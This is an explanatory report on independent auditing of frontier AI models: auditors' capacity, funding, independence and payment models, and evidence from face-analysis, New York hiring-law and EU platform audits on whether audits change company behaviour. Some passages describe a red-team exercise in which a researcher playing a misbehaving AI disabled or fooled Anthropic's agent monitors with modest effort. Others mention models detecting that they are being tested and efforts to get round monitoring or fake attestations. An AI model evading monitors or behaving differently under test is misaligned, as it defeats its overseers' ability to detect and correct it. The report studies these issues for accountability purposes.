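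Some critics think audits are the wrong priority. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, says only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. But audits and liability can support each other. An injured person's lawyer could use a published audit report to show that a company knew about a weakness, and a company that expects lawsuits has more reason to fix the problems its auditor finds.

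The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argues that an effective assessment needs a clear purpose and a scope and degree of independence that suit it. By this standard, a narrow compliance audit can be useful if nobody presents it as proof of safety. Illinois's requirement to publish the auditor's methods should help readers distinguish between the two. The state agency's first report on the law is due by 1 January 2029. The agency can use it to recommend changes, such as giving officials the unredacted audits or setting minimum standards for frameworks.

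## Who has the skill and money to do this work?

The White House accord and Illinois's audit law will soon create work for outside auditors, but few organisations could do it well. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges that only a few outside bodies can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

### Companies, non-profits, firms and governments

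Developers' own teams know how they trained a model, can examine every version of it, and don't have to negotiate for access. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to also bring in outsiders: to confirm the company's results, to try different methods, and to supply expertise or extra staff. Outsiders who only supply extra staff are closer to consultants than to auditors, because they are helping the company do its own work.

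Among the outside groups, METR publishes unusually detailed information about itself. It lists at least 24 technical staff on its website. Its money comes mainly from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database, gives revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025, but these figures come from an AI-written summary and need checking against METR's accounts. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

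Even so, METR's staff could do only a limited number of audits. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year and covered one question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. At that rate, assessing each risk once at each of the six companies in the accord would take 12 person-years, or half a year's work for all the technical staff METR lists. METR would also need specialists in subjects far from its own research, which is mostly about losing control of AI agents.

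Transluce, the non-profit that studied how models respond to different users, also builds software for analysing agents' transcripts. Apollo Research tests models for deception and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage leads, works on standards and policy for audits and does not compete for audit contracts.

Commercial firms have many more trained auditors, but most of them know little about frontier models. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have tried to combine the two by pairing a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. An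 audit like this would suit a company such as PocketOS better than it would suit Anthropic.

Government institutes vary widely in size. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the forerunner of CAISI in the 2024 budget. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many do work other than testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to produce tests: governments can build them, work with contractors, or give grants to outside groups, and companies can build their own. The best choice depends on the test. Governments are well placed to write tests that use classified knowledge of weapons, for example, while a company has a conflict of interest if the test could delay its own product.

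### Who funds the tests in system cards?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them, then looked for those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outside organisations were behind the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

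A small set of foundations, companies and government bodies funds much of this outside work. Some overlap would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, so the researchers compared the actual funding with a random pattern and found it significantly more concentrated. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that funders influence results. One large foundation interested in AI safety could produce the same pattern without commenting on any report.

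The study could only trace what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss an anonymous donation or a private contract. It also depends on what developers choose to cite, and reviews that an evaluator publishes separately, such as METR's work on Anthropic's research speed, may not appear in any system card. The study counts an afternoon with a public benchmark the same as months of expert testing, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how much of the total effort was internal.

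### What the money has bought

Much of the early money went into building tests. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

Tests become too easy as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. METR therefore had to build longer tasks, including those in MirrorCode, which it made with the research group Epoch AI. In MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. By June 2026, agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks, so these tests will need replacing too.

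Other spending has produced tools and findings that stay useful beyond a single model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of tests. METR has released it for others to use, and at least one government unit does. Donors also paid for an experiment inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher acted as a misbehaving AI and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. The experiment gave Anthropic a list of weaknesses and a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable.

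Auditors also have to protect what companies show them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its paid model access in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A small auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so it can't easily cut that spending.

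New grants are larger than the early ones. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI studies AI progress in general, so only part of this money is likely to support auditing. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, whose *Partner With Us* explains its earlier interest in funding better tests. The danger thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are useful only if such tests are accurate.

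These sums are tiny compared with spending on AI. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, roughly a thousand times METR's recent commitments. But this comparison is a poor guide to how much money auditing needs, because Meta's data centres also run its social networks, and an auditor can use a developer's computers instead of buying its own.

### The auditability programme

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a programme of research and trials to make the two highest assurance levels feasible at a reasonable cost. They want philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to fund it. Much of the research would adapt existing techniques to frontier models: confidential testing, proofs of training, alerts when an audited system changes, and output tests that detect altered weights. Researchers know much less about detecting altered instructions or filters.

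The programme would also pay for mathematical proofs that the auditors' tools have particular properties, such as never leaking a document. It would pay independent teams to attack the checks by trying to fake attestations, get round monitoring or run hidden systems. These attacks deserve early funding because they could show, before anyone relies on an expensive check, that it does not work. Most of the other priorities help an auditor establish which system a company is running and what it did with its computers, but not why a model behaves as it does, so interpretability needs separate funding.

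The trials would begin with methods that already exist, such as intensive vetting of the auditors, and record what fails. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could receive such funding or sell audits, including AVERI, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. The proposals may still be right, but funders should ask people outside this group which projects matter most.

### Is money the main constraint?

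There is good evidence that money limits this work. In late 2025 METR said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of research. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post by METR's founder, explains that judging developers' safety arguments requires staff who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with them on pay. Security, computing power and new tests add to the cost.

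Income can also be unreliable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while the organisation spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a grant for several years' work in the year they receive it, so Redwood's financial position probably changed less than its revenue did. Still, an organisation with such irregular income can't easily offer researchers long contracts.

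But more money would not have fixed some of the most serious failures in earlier audits. METR had just raised tens of millions of dollars when Anthropic dropped the check of its computing power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are also no technical standards, so evaluators design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

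The form of funding matters as well as the amount. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined evaluation in Africa and found a "structural mismatch, not simply a funding short-fall." Grants for single projects had produced good evaluations but did not pay for a permanent team to follow a system through its updates. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

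Lack of money is therefore probably the biggest constraint on small groups and on work outside rich countries. METR can now afford to grow, and seems to be shorter of access and experienced staff than of money. A large grant can pay for salaries within months, but people need years to gain the experience of leading several audits.

### The warning from Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, including $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and some of Enron's senior accountants had come from Andersen. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both that yearly income and many friendships at risk.

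AI auditors have similar ties to developers, most obviously through payment. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must never depend on an audit's result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an AI auditor's only clients were the six accord companies, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor could add customers outside the frontier companies, but selling consulting to the same six would recreate Andersen's problem.

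Donations can create a weaker version of the same tie. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%. The gifts came without restrictions, neither company gave money directly, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. But Anthropic employees may own shares in the company, so a damaging report could hurt some of Transluce's largest donors. The figures also leave out donors who had left a developer before they gave but may still hold shares. METR refuses all donations from current employees of frontier developers, which is a cleaner rule but excludes many people who understand the work and can afford to support it.

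Evaluators who refuse a developer's money still depend on its goodwill. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that developers set the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noted that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The assessors had no way to hold him to that promise. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such access is essential because testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which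 arose earlier in development.

Findings can also serve as publicity. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have used even somewhat frightening test results to their advantage. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. If the public comes to see evaluations as advertising, honest evaluators lose credibility.

Free access to models is worth a lot of money. METR makes "significant" use of free tokens, and several developers have let it use their models for general research when no evaluation was under way. A developer unhappy with a report could withdraw this access and disrupt unrelated work. Transluce discloses free access in the research that uses it. Paying the normal price would make auditors less dependent on developers, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access in that case alone.

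### Moving between the two sides

Staff also move between developers and evaluators. METR's senior economist, for example, came from OpenAI. Such hires bring knowledge that evaluators could hardly get elsewhere, but a former employee may have friends, shares or future job prospects at the company under review. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no direct shares in the company.

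The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has called for frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) observes that many of the forum's members share funders, board members and links to industry. A METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for these connections.

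This conflict differs from Andersen's. Donors who fear catastrophe have little reason to want a reassuring report, so their influence would be more likely to push evaluators to be alarmist, or to study catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms. Shared funders would be a more direct problem if these organisations began to check one another's audits, because a harsh verdict could hurt a colleague, a board member or a common donor.

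### Who should pay?

Each way of paying for audits creates different incentives:

| Payment | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the audited company | The company | Available now | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Donations | The evaluator proposes and the company agrees | No fee to lose | Few donors, and income may stop |
| Pooled fees | An independent fund | Leniency does not win work from the company | Somebody has to govern the fund |
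| Public funding | A government | Can come with legal powers | Priorities change with politics |
| Insurer demand | The insurer, or the company from an approved list | The insurer loses money if the audit is too generous | Little interest in losses above the policy limit |

Under a pooled system, six companies might each pay $5 million a year into a fund. An independent board would assign each company an auditor with no conflict of interest and pay the auditor from the $30 million. A company that disliked its report could not punish the auditor by cancelling next year's fee. It could still answer questions slowly or refuse documents, so auditors would also need a legal right of access. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want to separate who pays from who evaluates, and they treat collecting and distributing the money as separate design problems.

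Pooled fees would go further than the American reforms after Enron. Those reforms created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. But each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits. Suppose an insurer covers a company's coding agent for losses up to $10 million. If an audit overlooks a token that can delete customers' data, the insurer may have to pay. But it pays the same $10 million whether an accident costs $10 million or $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for work that would only reduce the loss from $1 billion to $10 million. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to help most with ordinary operational risks. They also urge governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude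 AI from their policies, as some are trying to do.

Buyers and funders can also create demand for audits. Governments could require an audit before they buy AI for hospitals or defence. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar condition for any grant, loan or contract that pays for an AI system, especially in poorer countries. The deployment budget would include the cost of an independent evaluation, and the contract would guarantee, before anyone knew the results, that they would be published. This could bring audits to systems that decide on welfare payments or medical care, which auditors of frontier models may never examine.

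### Training auditors and checking their work

Changing how auditors are paid would not help if they were incompetent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist ones in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Experts without the basic qualification could still do limited technical work. The programme would also train academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income.

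Several American states are moving towards officially approving auditors. Besides California's scheme, Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot in Connecticut that can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

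The evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), such standards cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so some of the people who wrote the rules also work under them. This is a reasonable way to start in a new field, but a voluntary standard can't remove a bad auditor from the market.

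Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but it would be independent of the civil service so that it could pay competitive salaries. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to make it harder for industry to control.

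The overseer could check some audits by having a second team repeat them. If two teams often disagreed about the same evidence, the criteria might be at fault rather than either team. The overseer would need to see everything the first auditor saw, including evidence the company redacted from the public report. Most developers have only just begun to give outside auditors access, and this would require them to trust one more outsider with their secrets.

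Strict oversight could also drive good auditors away. An auditor's fee is small compared with the damage a frontier model could cause, and a company might sue over a report that lowered its share price. Some auditors might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where their work would matter most. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable when something goes wrong.

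## Do audits change what companies do?

Even a skilled, well-funded and independent auditor can write a report that changes nothing. Five steps lie between a finding and an improvement:

- Discovery: the auditor finds a problem.
- Disclosure: the auditor tells somebody who can act on it, such as the company, a regulator or the public.
- Response: the company changes the system, its safeguards or who may use it.
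- Verification: somebody other than the company checks that the change works.
- Consequence: a company that leaves the problem alone loses something, such as money, customers or permission to operate.

Many audit findings have not led to a confirmed fix. For example, METR has not verified OpenAI's fixes to the system that monitors the company's internal agents. If each of the first four steps succeeded for 80% of the problems that reached it, only 41% of problems would end in a confirmed fix.

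### Responses to findings about frontier models

The broadest evidence on how developers respond comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three co-authors collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

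| Findings | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|
| 1,120 | Every distinct finding about a frontier model, from 449 reports |
| 211 | Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
| 179 | Results that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance |
| 154 (86.0% of the 179) | No specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company |

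To count as a response, a mitigation had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to publicly document the mitigation and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose an institute reports that a named model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus, and the developer's next system card mentions "stronger biological safeguards". The mention would not count, because the card neither describes the safeguard nor connects it to the institute's report.

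A finding without a documented response may still have led to a fix. The company may have said nothing because a description would help attackers, or it may have described the fix without crediting the outsiders. For findings from August 2026, companies had at most three and a half months to respond before the study came out. The researchers also started from published reports, so they would miss problems that evaluators raised privately and the developer fixed before release. Evaluation may work best in those cases. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%.

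The count could also overstate how well companies respond to findings, because a developer can credit an outside report for a change it had already planned, and a documented mitigation may not work. The 86% figure therefore mainly measures how often outsiders cannot trace a serious finding to a fix. This is a problem even if many fixes exist, because outsiders cannot test fixes they do not know about.

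Governments did not often act on adverse findings. The Belfer Center study found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for response, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Three older audit regimes offer some evidence on whether such rules work.

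### A public audit of face analysis

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, and showed that their programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then tested the new versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, compared with 8.66% and 6.60% of everyone tested. Both companies' overall error rates were well above those of the three companies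 that Gender Shades had named.

This comparison suggests that the named companies improved because of the publicity, and not just because the whole industry was getting better. It does not prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way before, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their programs to the kind of photographs in the test. A lower error rate also does not settle whether the police, for example, should use such software at all.

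Still, Raji and Buolamwini had an advantage over the Belfer researchers because they measured the programs again, so they didn't have to rely on companies to announce their fixes or give anyone credit. Such follow-ups are rare. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), a later version of their paper, they wrote that they still "struggle to understand the real-world impact" of audits.

### New York City's hiring law

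Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit measures how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

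For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and candidate notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking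 the law or is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results also look better than they should. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. The incentives help explain this, since the city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

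Missing data can hide a problem even in the posted audits. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Most reported no ratio that suggested a violation of the 0.8 rule, but the researchers found that many of the tools could have violated it when they accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.7.

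The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were potential violations of particular requirements, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

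The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations proactively, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had found. It said that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but little evidence could be expected with so few working complaint channels.

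The law did change some behaviour. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers gave up the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants benefited only if the human reviewers who replaced the tools were fairer, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

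### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves companies less room to decide that they are exempt. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must hire an independent auditor every year. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must then publish a report on what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. Google's report for 2025, for example, lists the measures it has taken or plans to take and gives reasons for rejecting other recommendations. The public can therefore see how a company responds to its audit, which is seldom possible for frontier models.

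KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first two rounds:

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are a poor guide, since most services failed at least one obligation. In the second round, X (formerly Twitter) received no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open investigations. The opinions on single obligations are more informative. Negative opinions on recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, disappeared, while negative opinions on handling users' complaints became more common.

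The fall from 11% to 6% probably overstates the improvement. Four services were new in the second round. More importantly, each year's percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a change from a negative opinion to no opinion looks like progress. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

X's case shows that a negative audit opinion can disappear without the company fixing the problem. In the first round, the consulting firm FTI found that X had not properly assessed or reduced the risks its service posed to society. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different conclusion. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO.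 BDO followed an industry group's guidance that auditors should often withhold an opinion where the Commission is investigating, and gave no opinion on X's obligations to assess and reduce these risks.

Verification was also weak. According to the audit report published by X (2025), BDO did not examine X's own account of how it was following up the audit. The next yearly audit could check whether the fixes worked, but that is less likely if a new auditor withholds its opinion on the same subject.

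In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The fine can't be credited to the audits, because the Commission had opened its investigation in 2023, before the first audit reports came out, and it bases its decisions on its own findings. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company involved and one with the fine against X. The threat of such penalties may have made platforms take their auditors more seriously, but these figures can't show whether it did.

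### Why some audits had more effect

| | Face analysis | New York hiring tools | EU platforms | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Results published by company | Reports scattered across employers' websites | Long reports, published yearly | Published reports, some with redactions |
| Named target | The companies that made the software | Employers, most of which lease it | The platforms | The developers |
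| Legal force | None | Duty to audit, but not to fix bias | Duty to audit and respond; possible fines | Mostly voluntary so far |
| Follow-up testing | The same test, repeated | Yearly audits that the city rarely checked | Yearly audits, sometimes by a new auditor | No general requirement |
| Company's discretion over coverage | None | Nearly total | Little | Considerable, through control of access |
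| Observed effect | Large fall in errors | Few posted audits; some employers dropped the tools | Fewer negative opinions, partly for other reasons | Documented response to 25 of 179 serious findings |

The four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. They do show that a legal duty to audit isn't enough by itself, because most of New York's employers published nothing despite having one, while the face-analysis companies made large improvements without one. New York's low numbers are most likely due to employers' discretion, since they took on a legal risk by posting an audit and almost none by declaring themselves exempt.

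An audit's effect also depends on whether the named company can fix the problem. IBM could retrain its own program, but a New York employer that leases a hiring tool usually can't change the model or even see its training data. The employer's realistic choices are to complain to the vendor, accept the result or stop using the tool. The law would probably have worked better if it had also put duties on vendors, although a city has little power over companies based elsewhere.

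Face analysis was also an unusually easy case because the audit gave each company a number that anyone could understand, and engineers knew how to improve it. A developer that learns its model can recognise when it is being tested may not know how to stop this. Publicity alone may then encourage the developer to hide the problem, or to train the model to pass the particular test that exposed it.

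Follow-up testing helps with both dangers, especially if the tests are new. In the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose, a company would document and justify its corrective actions to the verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the setting where people use it and look for regressions, which are new faults that a fix introduces. For example, a developer might stop its model from helping with dangerous biology by making it refuse ordinary medical questions too. Both the company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, so the company could not hide a failed retest.

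The public would see a shorter statement of what the verifier examined, the result and its limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. Longer reports take more work and may expose weaknesses to attackers, but readers need some detail to judge whether a promised fix addresses the problem.

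### Do weak audits do harm?

A weak audit may be worse than none if it makes people less vigilant. Gerchick and colleagues show that the audits under New York's law could not prove that hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although some news outlets wrote when the law took effect that companies would have to prove this. Besides the missing data, some audits used test data instead of the employer's own applicants, and the statistics did not always reflect how employers used the tools. An employer could truthfully say that its tool had undergone an independent bias audit even if the result was bad.

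The European audits can be misunderstood in similar ways. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025), a legal scholar who read most of the first reports, points out that the accounting firm EY used the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook, along with Facebook's own definitions of terms such as "timely". EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. For YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithms. Holznagel notes that those algorithms are among the main risks the law is supposed to address. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors checked compliance with the rules on algorithms, also found inconsistent methods and uneven technical depth.

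Voluntary tests of frontier models may also shift the burden of proof onto outsiders. If a company can release a model unless outsiders show that it is dangerous, a short test that finds nothing favours the company, even when the testers say they can't certify the model as safe.

Defenders of imperfect audits can reply that much of this criticism was possible only because the audits exist. Researchers could calculate what missing data might hide because employers had to publish their numbers. Holznagel learned from the auditor's report that Facebook allows a user seven violations in a year before imposing a 24-hour block. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first European reports a step forward in accountability and transparency. Early audits also train people and create procedures that lawmakers can later strengthen. FTI's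 first audit of X shows that a willing auditor can write a much more critical report under the same law.

The reply works best where reports contain enough detail for critics to find their weaknesses and somebody has the time to look. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing New York's audits, and few customers or journalists will do that. A one-line public claim of a "successful independent audit" gives critics no such detail, so an audit law should at least require the scope and the main limitation to appear beside the conclusion.

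It is hard to say how much harm false reassurance does. News coverage shows that reporters misunderstood New York's law, but it doesn't show that applicants trusted employers more because of it. Most applicants probably never saw an audit, since even trained students could rarely find one. False reassurance is more likely to affect lawmakers, who may put off stronger rules if they believe auditors already have the problem under control.
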